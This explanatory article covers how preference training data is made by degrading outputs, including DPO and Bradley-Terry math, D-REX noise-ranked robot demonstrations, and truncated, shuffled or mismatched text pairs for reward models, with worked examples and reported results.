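# Making preference training data by degrading model outputs

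## Preference pairs and the idea of damaging an answer

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then usually on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. They then train it on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers. The one marked as better is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. Training shifts the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

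In the early systems, people supplied the preference labels. A cheaper method is to take a decent answer, damage it, and record the damaged version as the rejected one. Nobody has to compare the two answers, because the damaged one is assumed to be worse. Researchers used this idea to rank robot demonstrations in 2019 and have since applied it to language models. Its success depends on whether people would prefer the undamaged version and on what a model learns from such pairs.

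### How comparisons train a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe that much later work starts from. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five ranked answers give ten pairs, and each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. The labels were also noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time.

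From the pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, and large positive numbers come close to one. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is 82%. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. If the person had picked the other answer, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

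The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, points out that the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the slightly stronger result that shifting the scores by any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself. "Chosen" is also a relative term, since both answers in a pair may be wrong and the chosen one just less bad.

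In the 2022 recipe the reward model goes on to score fresh answers from the language model, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. Write q(y) for the probability that the starting model, kept frozen as a reference, gives to answer y, and p(y) for the probability under the model in training. For a given reward and a given penalty strength β, the best possible model multiplies each q(y) by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

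r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant involves a sum over all possible answers, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] )

The ratio p(chosen)/q(chosen) measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and p(rejected)/q(rejected) does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls when the first ratio grows relative to the second. Because both ratios compare the model with the reference model, a preference that the model already had does not lower the loss. The number β determines how strong a preference a given change in probability represents. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to make the loss low, and the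 model stays nearer its starting point.

At the start, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.63 when β is 0.1. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

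The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. If the rejected answer is a damaged copy that matches the chosen one up to some word, the terms before that word cancel in the loss, so the model learns only from that word onward.

DPO is still widely used. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to its low compute requirements and partly to its usefulness on tasks where no program can check the answer.

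### Getting the label from the construction

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the making of preference data into three tasks: writing candidate answers, judging them, and turning the judgements into pairs or rankings. Judging is usually a separate step, in which someone compares existing answers to find out which is better.

People can do this, but their labels are expensive. The common substitute is an LLM judge, a language model asked to score or compare answers. LLM judges work at any scale, but Song collects studies in which they favoured longer answers, the answer that came first, and answers from their own model family. One simple countermeasure is to present each pair in both orders. It is not entirely clear how far AI feedback has replaced people. According to the RLHF Book, academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data,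 while the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

Degradation means deliberately making an answer worse. Making the worse answer also produces the preference label, so no separate judge is needed. For example, whoever deletes a step from a set of instructions knows which version lacks it. This keeps a judge's biases out of the label, but the label then depends on an assumption about what people prefer, and the damage may leave traces unrelated to quality.

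The methods differ in what they damage:

- **The answer.** Someone, or a program, takes a finished answer and deletes a sentence, shuffles the order or inserts a planted error, a mistake put there on purpose. Everything else stays as it was.
- **The prompt or another input.** A model writes the rejected answer under spoiled conditions. In an example from the RLHF Book, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The model writes one poem from this prompt and another from a prompt without the rule about the letter. Both poems then go into the data under the full prompt, so the second one breaks a rule that was never in its own prompt.
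- **The model that writes.** A larger model writes the chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. Curci and colleagues study pairs of this type. Nobody tampers with any text or any prompt.

Degrading an answer gives more control than pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model, but the errors may be less realistic. Someone who makes a pair by deleting part of an answer knows exactly how the two versions differ. Answers from two models may differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference the training picks up. But the smaller model's mistakes are ones that a model really makes, while a planted error may be unlike anything a model would write unprompted.

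Some automatic labels come from judging existing answers rather than degrading them. In mathematics, for example, a program can check a batch of answers and pair a correct one with an incorrect one.

The builder of a degraded pair also controls how bad the rejected answer is, which limits what a model can learn from the pair. Zhao argues that, in preference data generally, a model may learn only coarse distinctions, such as format, if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, and that labels are unreliable if the answers are too similar.

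### A graded series

An answer can also be damaged in steps. A graded series is versions of one answer, ordered by increasing damage. Suppose the question is how to bleed a radiator, and the answer has six sentences: "Turn the heating off and let the radiator cool. Hold a cloth under the bleed valve. Open the valve a quarter turn until the hissing stops and water appears. Close the valve. Check the pressure gauge on the boiler. Your radiator should now heat evenly."

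Deleting one sentence at a time from the end gives four damaged versions. The last two columns of the table show two sets of invented scores.

| Version | Newly missing | Even scores | Uneven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | the closing remark | 3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | checking the gauge | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | closing the valve | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | opening the valve | 0 | 0.0 |

Five versions give ten preference pairs. Version 0 is the chosen answer in four of them, version 1 in three, version 2 in two, and version 3 in one. A contractor's ranking of five answers also gives ten pairs. In both cases the pairs reuse the same five answers, so they provide much less information than ten independent comparisons.

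The ten pairs determine the order of the versions but not the size of the gaps between them. Both sets of scores in the table rank all ten pairs correctly, as would any other set that decreases at every step from version 0 to version 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the even scores give each version a 73% chance of beating the next one down, while the uneven scores give chances of 52%, 60%, 90% and 57%. The uneven scores are surely more accurate, since a reader loses nothing by missing the closing remark but ends up with a wet carpet if they never close the valve.

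Human comparisons could distinguish a small gap in quality from a large one. If 52 readers in 100 prefer version 0 to version 1, and 90 in 100 prefer version 2 to version 3, the frequencies show that the second gap is larger. Labels from construction come out the same way every time, so they have no such frequencies to learn from. No finite set of scores fits these labels best, because doubling all the scores in the table lowers the loss on all ten pairs, and doubling them again lowers it further. The gaps between a trained reward model's scores therefore depend more on the length of training and the model's own limits than on human preferences. DPO has the same weakness, and Zhao describes a variant, IPO, that aims for a fixed margin so that the gaps don't keep widening.

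Ratings on a scale would supply some of the missing information, according to Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, because they show how much better one answer is, not just which is better. But they are harder to calibrate. Human datasets often discard strength of preference as well. The RLHF Book describes early work that asked people for their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each reply to a better-or-worse label for training.

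Even the order depends on an assumption. The ordering assumption is that, for every prompt in the data and any two versions of the answer, a person drawn at random from the people whose preferences matter is more likely than not to prefer the less damaged version. A much stronger assumption would be hard to justify, because careful human labellers often disagree.

The assumption looks safe for versions 2 and 3 of the radiator answer, but it is doubtful for versions 0 and 1, because many readers would prefer the answer without its closing remark. The construction still marks version 1, which lacks the remark, as rejected. This kind of error is worse than ordinary labelling mistakes by tired contractors, which go in both directions and partly cancel out over a large dataset. A rule that deletes closing remarks produces the same wrong label for every answer that ends with one, so adding more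 data doesn't cancel the error out.

### Artefacts and surface-feature accuracy

A reward model can learn the wrong thing from pairs that all satisfy the ordering assumption. In all ten radiator pairs, the chosen answer is longer, so a reward model that only counted words would order every pair correctly without learning anything about radiators.

An artefact is a feature that gives away which answer was damaged but has nothing to do with quality. Length, bullet points and bold type are typical candidates, and later experiments show that models do learn from such features. To measure how strongly a feature f gives the label away, Curci and colleagues use what can be called its surface-feature accuracy:

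accuracy of f = P(f(chosen) > f(rejected)) + ½ P(f(chosen) = f(rejected))

This is the share of pairs in which someone who looked only at f would identify the chosen answer, tossing a coin when the two answers tie on f. One half means the feature is uninformative. Below one half, the feature predicts the rejected answer, so one instead reports the accuracy of using its absence to predict the chosen answer.

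Suppose that 90% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers contain a bulleted list, independently of each other. Only the chosen answer has a list in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. Both have one in 27% and neither has one in 7%, so 34% of pairs are ties. Picking the answer with a list, and guessing at random on ties, therefore has an accuracy of 0.63 + 0.34/2 = 0.80. Curci and colleagues derive a shortcut for features that are either present or absent. The accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates, which here gives 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.80.

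Their proof assumes that the two answers are independent, which is false when the rejected answer is an edited copy of the chosen one. The shortcut still works in that case. Suppose the editing removes the list from some answers and never adds one. Then only the chosen answer has a list in 60% of pairs, both have one in 30% and neither does in 10%. Counting each tie as half, the accuracy is again 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. Copying does help with any feature that the editing leaves alone, because that feature is tied in every pair and scores exactly one half. But length in the radiator series scores 1.0, the worst possible value.

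High accuracy does not prove that a feature is an artefact. The phrase "close the valve" also predicts the chosen answer in the radiator pairs, as it should. Somebody has to decide which features ought to be irrelevant. An overall accuracy of one half does not prove that a feature is harmless, either. Lists might predict the chosen answer with accuracy 0.80 on mathematics prompts and the rejected answer with accuracy 0.80 on coding prompts. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy is one half, but a model that has the prompt as input can still exploit both patterns.

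## Robot demonstrations ranked by added noise

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy demonstrations of a task, but the robot rarely outperforms the demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), an algorithm that overcame this limit in simulation. D-REX adds random actions to a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour and assumes that noisier runs are worse. A trajectory, the record of one run, takes the place of an answer, and the amount of noise determines the preference label.

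### From one demonstration to thousands of pairs

D-REX extends T-REX. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has already ranked. Its reward model scores every state the robot passes through, and the sum of these scores is the trajectory's score. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two sums in each pair of trajectories. T-REX needed only a modest set of ranked demonstrations, whereas earlier preference-learning systems had needed thousands of human comparisons, but someone still had to rank the demonstrations.

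D-REX produces the ranking automatically:

1. **Clone the demonstrator.** A neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that performs about as well as the average demonstration.
2. **Add noise.** The cloned policy runs at several noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε and otherwise comes from the clone.
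3. **Label the pairs.** Of two trajectories with different noise levels, the less noisy one counts as better.
4. **Fit a reward model.** This step is T-REX, applied to the automatic labels.
5. **Optimise the reward.** Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to collect as much of the learned reward as possible.

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues started from one demonstration of 1,000 steps. They ran the clone five times at each of 20 noise levels, from 0 to 0.95, which gave 100 trajectories and 4,750 pairs with different noise levels. For Atari video games, they used ten demonstrations and five noise levels, with 20 runs at each level. They trained the reward model on short clips cut from these trajectories, which increased the number of pairs to 5,000 for each of three networks in the robot tasks and 40,000 for each game.

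### Why a ranking says more than a good example

A demonstration of the best behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour equally good. A single strict preference between two behaviours rules out this reward function.

To measure what remains open, Brown and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with a weight vector w of length at most one. The reward ambiguity is the volume of the set of weight vectors consistent with what the learner knows. If trajectory A is better than trajectory B, and Φ stands for a trajectory's feature totals, then

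w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

This inequality is a half-space constraint. It cuts the space of weights in two with a flat boundary and discards one side.

Suppose a walking robot's runs are scored on two features, distance covered and time spent upright. The best run scores (1, 1). In a second run the robot covers the distance but falls at the end, scoring (1, 0), and in a third it stands still, scoring (0, 1). A learner that knows only that the first run is best can infer that neither feature has a negative weight, which leaves a quarter of the disc of possible weights. If it also knows that the second run beats the third, it can infer that distance matters more than staying upright, which leaves an eighth. Brown and colleagues proved that a complete ranking never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, because the ranking includes every comparison with the best policy plus the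 comparisons among the rest.

They also estimated how quickly comparisons reduce the ambiguity. If each random constraint eliminates half of the wrong reward functions that remain, the number needed to remove x% of them is

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

Removing 90% takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 constraints, so four are enough. Removing 99% takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6, so seven are enough. Seven halvings leave 1/128, or about 0.8%.

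The halving is an approximation because the derivation assumes that every wrong reward function is equally easy to eliminate, but most comparisons don't rule out those close to the true one. With two features and constraints in uniformly random directions, k constraints leave on average 1/(k + 1) of the disc, so seven leave 12.5% rather than the 0.8% that halving predicts. The formula is more accurate with many features, because most wrong weight vectors are then far from the true one.

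Pairs made by adding noise fit the formula even less well. A random constraint would need a comparison in a random direction, labelled with the true reward. Brown and colleagues call this infeasible in practice and offer noise as a heuristic. All the D-REX trajectories come from one cloned policy and differ mainly in how random they are, so many pairs repeat nearly the same comparison. In the walking example, if noise reduced both features equally, every pair would constrain the two weights to have a positive sum, so a thousand pairs would leave half the disc, the same as one pair.

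Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how much ambiguity a large set of noise-made trajectories can leave. They added six levels of noise to expert policies and formed all 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories. The labels came from the true reward, so none of them was wrong. The reward models ordered between 93% and 98% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them did badly:

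| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The model scored these failing policies higher than successful ones. Trajectories from partly trained policies worked no better, so the problem was not unique to noise. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when there were enough pairs. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

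### How far D-REX passed the demonstrator

The two robot tasks in the D-REX experiments were of this easier kind. HalfCheetah has to run forward, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, has to hop forward. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The table gives the true scores, which D-REX never received. Its last column shows the scores from a check described below, in which the reward was one point per time step.

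| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not run |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | not run |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
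| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, by 77% in Hopper and 418% in HalfCheetah. The "extrapolation" in its name refers to this improvement beyond the demonstrations, and later work on language models looks for the same effect using pairs of outputs from a stronger and a weaker model. The scores somewhat overstate what a user could expect, because Brown and colleagues trained three policies per task and reported the one with the best true score, which a user without the true score could not identify. The Hopper result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL, an established imitation method, scored higher on that task, at 2,700.

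In the Atari results, the huge Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q\*bert, Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration. That average includes a 168% loss on Pong, but such a percentage means little when scores can be negative. The other five games average a gain of 81%, most of it from Beam Rider.

Better play usually makes a game last longer, so a reward model might learn only to reward long games. The one-point-per-step check tests for this by rewarding survival alone. That was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. It failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can make the game last by doing nothing, but D-REX learned to play both. D-REX therefore learned more than survival, although survival could account for a good part of its largest gains.

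Brown and colleagues did not run this check on the robots. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found the same artefact in Hopper. If a run ends when the robot falls, any constant positive reward correlates almost perfectly with the true reward. They switched off the rule that ends a run after a fall for their own comparisons.

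For the Atari games, D-REX also needed some rankings based on human knowledge. Without them, the trained policy sometimes stayed on the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely, so Brown and colleagues added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them below everything else.

### Whether more noise means worse behaviour

D-REX relies on the ordering assumption, but with the true score in place of human preference. Simulators compute that score, so the assumption is easy to test. Brown and colleagues found that as the noise level increased, the clone's average score fell almost steadily to that of purely random actions.

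The labels compare individual trajectories, not averages, so a label can be wrong when a lucky noisy run beats an unlucky clean one. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable. They also found that in most of the Atari games, a clone with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for instance, it might never release a new ball after losing one. A few random actions got it moving again, so they set the lowest noise level in the Atari experiments to 0.02 instead of zero.

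Their theoretical argument also allows for exceptions. If the clone picks the right action with probability β, a run of T steps contains about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) wrong actions. For T = 1,000 and β = 0.8, that is 200 wrong actions without noise, 600 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. Mistakes increase with noise, but the formula counts them all equally. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that a random action matters much less while a robot is idle than during a manoeuvre.

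Even a correct ranking of demonstrations doesn't show how much they differ in quality. A 2020 study by Chen and colleagues measured how performance changed as they added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, and the position of its steep section depended on the task and the policy. A fitted S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for the spacing they attribute to D-REX.

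They derived that spacing from the ranking loss. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and hold the scores of the first and third fixed. The middle score r₂ then affects only two comparisons, and the loss is lowest when the two gaps are equal:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2

The noise levels do not appear in this result, so a middle trajectory with 1% noise would get the same score as one with 50%, as long as the other two had 0% and 100%. The theorem exaggerates the problem by treating the scores as numbers that can be set freely. A real reward model computes them from the states in each trajectory, and a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one, so it would be hard for the model to score that run halfway between the other two.

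Chen and colleagues replaced the ranking with a regression. They inferred a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations with an existing method, AIRL. They then added noise to the policy, scored the noisy runs with the rough reward, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and trained a new reward model to match the curve. Policies trained on this reward outscored D-REX by 2,853 to 1,619 in HalfCheetah, 3,298 to 1,574 in Hopper and 3,944 to 2,185 in Ant, a four-legged walker. On a real table-tennis robot, the method produced a topspin stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the human demonstrations did.

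The curve explains only part of the improvement, because Chen and colleagues also changed how they made the noisy runs. When both methods learned from runs of a cloned policy, as in the original D-REX, their rewards correlated about equally with the true reward: 0.88 for the curve and 0.85 for the ranking in HalfCheetah, 0.65 and 0.62 in Ant, and roughly zero for both in Hopper. The curve did clearly better only with the new runs, and mainly in Ant, where its correlation was 0.97 and the ranking's was 0.20.

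Some behaviour is also worse than random. A HalfCheetah that acts at random goes nowhere on average, while one that runs backwards scores even lower, and no amount of noise reliably makes it run backwards. In their 2021 study, Chen and colleagues therefore tried damaging the learner instead of its actions, by giving it fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or a stronger penalty on its weights. The penalty worked very well in HalfCheetah, where the final policy scored 8,022. In Ant, all three kinds of damage led to final policies worse than the best demonstration, and a stronger penalty did not always produce a worse policy. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while one trained with a penalty of 10 behaved randomly.

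Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Imitating the Imperfect* that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. They report no D-REX experiment to support this, though the stuck Atari clones show that ranking by noise can fail even in simple games. They also object that D-REX fixes its reward model before training the new policy, which may then reach states outside the reward model's training data, as happened when the robot carried its spoon behind the person's head. Their method keeps updating the scoring model with the new policy's behaviour.

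## Text cut short, shuffled or matched to the wrong prompt

A program can damage text by a fixed rule, much as D-REX damaged a robot's behaviour with random actions. It can cut an answer off halfway, shuffle its sentences, or replace it with an answer to another prompt. Making preference pairs this way takes very little compute because it doesn't require a language model. But a reward model can often identify the damaged text by a single clue rather than by its quality.

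### Three rules in one pipeline

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, applied all three rules to very small language models, with 70 to 410 million parameters. Their texts came from TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles). The original continuation of a text was the chosen answer, and each rule produced a third of the rejected answers.

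Suppose the prompt is "Tom took his red kite to the park", and the story continues: "The wind was strong. It pulled the kite into a tree. His father climbed up and brought it down."

| Rule | Rejected continuation | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation at half the length | The wind was strong. It pulled the kite into | Completeness |
| Sentence shuffling | His father climbed up and brought it down. The wind was strong. It pulled the kite into a tree. | Coherence |
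| Mismatch with another example | Lily put the cake in the oven. Soon the kitchen smelled sweet. | Relevance |

For each of the fifteen combinations of five models and three text collections, Haque and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on 10,000 texts. They then turned a copy of it into a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. They trained the reward model for only two passes over the pairs, to lower the risk of it learning brittle patterns. Finally, they trained the language model for 250 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

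Haque and colleagues do not report how often the reward models ordered unseen pairs correctly, so the reward models may have learned all three lessons or only the easiest one. They do estimate a win rate, which is the chance that the reward model scores a continuation written after PPO above one written before it:

| Language model | Stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48.6% | 45.7% | 48.6% |
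| Pythia-160M | 52.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 59.9% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 53.0% | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 59.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |

The win rate was above 50% in seven of the fifteen cases. Only three of these gains were statistically significant: the two near 60% on stories and the 56.5% on Wikipedia. The drop to 39.9% was also significant.

Haque and colleagues attribute the pattern to fluency. They measured it by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and all the larger gains came from models with a perplexity below 20 before PPO. But three models below that threshold gained nothing. All three were writing news, on which no model improved, so the kind of text may matter as much as fluency. Haque and colleagues concede that pairs made by rules may limit what the reward model can distinguish, and that human labels could help with more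 complex texts.

Even the gains are hard to interpret, because the reward model that PPO was optimising was also used to determine the wins. In all three significant cases, the continuations shared fewer words with the original text after PPO. On Wikipedia, the overlap score fell from 0.206 to 0.141. A good continuation can differ from the original, so the lower overlap doesn't prove that the writing got worse, but no human readers checked the quality.

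The rules save money, though not much compared with using an LLM judge. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used similar rules to make 22,000 pairs of image captions in ten seconds on one processor core. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, estimated that making ten public preference datasets, with about 849,000 pairs in total, would cost $3,700 for writing the answers and $1,979 for judging them at GPT-4o's prices. At those rates, 22,000 pairs would cost about $147, including $51 for judging.

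### Clues that make reading unnecessary

Take the truncated pairs, and let f be 1 if a text ends with a complete sentence and 0 if it stops mid-sentence. If every chosen answer ends properly and every rejected answer stops mid-sentence, f is higher for the chosen answer in every pair and there are no ties. Its surface-feature accuracy is therefore

1 + ½ × 0 = 1

If 10% of the chosen answers also stopped mid-sentence, perhaps because the source texts had been trimmed to a maximum length, the accuracy would still be 0.5 + (0.9 − 0)/2 = 0.95. Length is just as good a clue, since the halved text is always shorter than the full one.

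Readers dislike answers that stop mid-sentence, so such an ending is a real flaw as well as an artefact of the cutting. Completeness is much broader, though. A reward model that checked only the final punctuation mark would give a high score to an answer that ignored half the instructions and then ended with a full stop. Cutting at the end of a sentence removes this clue, but the damaged answer is still shorter than the original.

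Shuffling sentences is cleaner than cutting text short because it keeps the same words and length, so neither length nor a mid-sentence ending reveals which answer is worse. The reward model has to use the order, but the position of a single sentence can be enough. Suppose that every story has ten sentences and closes with "The end." A random shuffle moves that sentence away from the end nine times in ten, so checking only the last sentence, and guessing when both versions end the same way, has an accuracy of 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95. Shuffling may also leave very short passages unchanged. Two sentences stay in their original order half the time, and unless the program checks for this, it produces a pair of identical answers with one marked as worse.

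Mixing the three degradation rules in equal shares weakens each clue without removing it. A reward model that only checks for a proper ending is right on every truncated pair and on half of the others, for an overall accuracy of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.67. When both answers end properly, it could instead pick the one that shares more words with the prompt. If this second check identifies 95% of the mismatched answers, overall accuracy rises to (1 + 0.95 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.82. The model would then score 82% on unseen pairs without being able to tell orderly text from shuffled text. Measuring accuracy separately for each rule would reveal this failure.

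Li and colleagues' version of shuffling also dropped about 30% of the sentences, so the rejected caption was on average only 0.69 times as long as the chosen one. Most of their pairs came from swapping single words, which doesn't change the length, so over the whole dataset the rejected captions were only about 5% shorter. Length still affected the reward models, but in opposite directions, even though they were trained on the same pairs. The one built on a 2-billion-parameter model tended to give shorter answers higher scores, while the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model tended to give longer answers higher scores. In a benchmark category that is sensitive to length, the smaller one scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

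### Why mismatched answers teach topic

Accuracy figures are most misleading when captions are matched to the wrong image. Li and colleagues trained a reward model only to prefer correctly matched captions over mismatched ones, and it ranked 99% of such pairs correctly. But it scored only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark with human preference labels. Before this training, the same model scored 56.3% using its own probabilities as the scores. Training on a mixture of edits to the correct caption gave 58.2%.

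Li and colleagues explain the failure by working out what the best possible reward model would learn if it could give any answer any score. When the rejected answers are random answers to other prompts, its score is, up to a constant and a change of scale,

r = log( P(answer | prompt) / P(answer) )

This ratio compares how common an answer is for the given prompt with how common it is in the whole dataset. Suppose 1% of all answers are about radiators, and 80% of answers on every topic are careful and 20% are careless. For a radiator prompt, the ratio is 0.8/0.008 = 100 for careful answers and 0.2/0.002 = 100 for careless ones. The scores are equal because quality cancels out, so they depend only on topic.

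The cancellation doesn't happen when the rejected answers are damaged answers on the same topic. If 30% of the rejected radiator answers still looked careful and 70% looked careless, the ratio would be 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.7 for careful answers and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.3 for careless ones, so the careful answers would score higher.

Mismatched answers can still be useful for training if they are hard to rule out. Fan and colleagues cut mathematical web pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens (words or word fragments). The first 512 tokens were the prompt and the remaining 1,024 were the chosen answer. The rejected answers were the continuations of the other chunks in the same training batch, so a batch of 32 chunks gave 32 × 31 = 992 pairs. All continuations had the same length, and any of them could begin or end mid-sentence, so neither length nor an incomplete sentence showed which answer was the chosen one.

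A reward model trained on 11 million tokens of this text gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, and up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. When Fan and colleagues split the text only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain fell to 0.8 points. They attribute the difference to the makeup of the batches. With free splitting, many chunks in a batch came from the same page, so the rejected continuations were on the right topic and the reward model had to identify which one followed from the prompt. Splitting at sentence ends discarded many chunks and left batches of unrelated passages, which were easy to tell apart.

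Fan and colleagues added a penalty that holds all scores near zero, to keep the score gaps from widening without limit. They had a language model write several solutions to each school mathematics problem and used the reward model to pick one. Accuracy was about five points higher than with the untrained reward model when they used the penalty, and 2.8 points higher when they didn't. Without the penalty, accuracy also fell as the number of solutions grew, eventually dropping below that of random picking.

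Reinforcement learning with a larger reward model, trained in the same way, raised the score of a language model with 3 billion parameters from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. An untrained version of that reward model, with a randomly initialised scoring layer, raised the score to 39.9%, so the mismatched pairs account for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

### Cutting both answers

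Truncation has another use, in which the cut does not supply the label. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, took ordinary preference pairs and shortened both answers by the same proportion, keeping only the beginning of each. The labels stayed as they were. They trained reward models from Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tested them on the original RewardBench:

| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
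|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Training on the first half of each answer matched or beat training on the full text, except on UltraFeedback, where it scored 0.6 points lower. Keeping the first 40% also worked well on the other datasets, but scored two points lower on UltraFeedback. People wrote the SHP answers, so the effect does not depend on how language models write.

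Some large changes do not show in the totals. Nearly all of the RLHFlow improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. With the first halves of the Skywork answers, a gain of seven points on reasoning offset a loss of nearly eight on ordinary chat.

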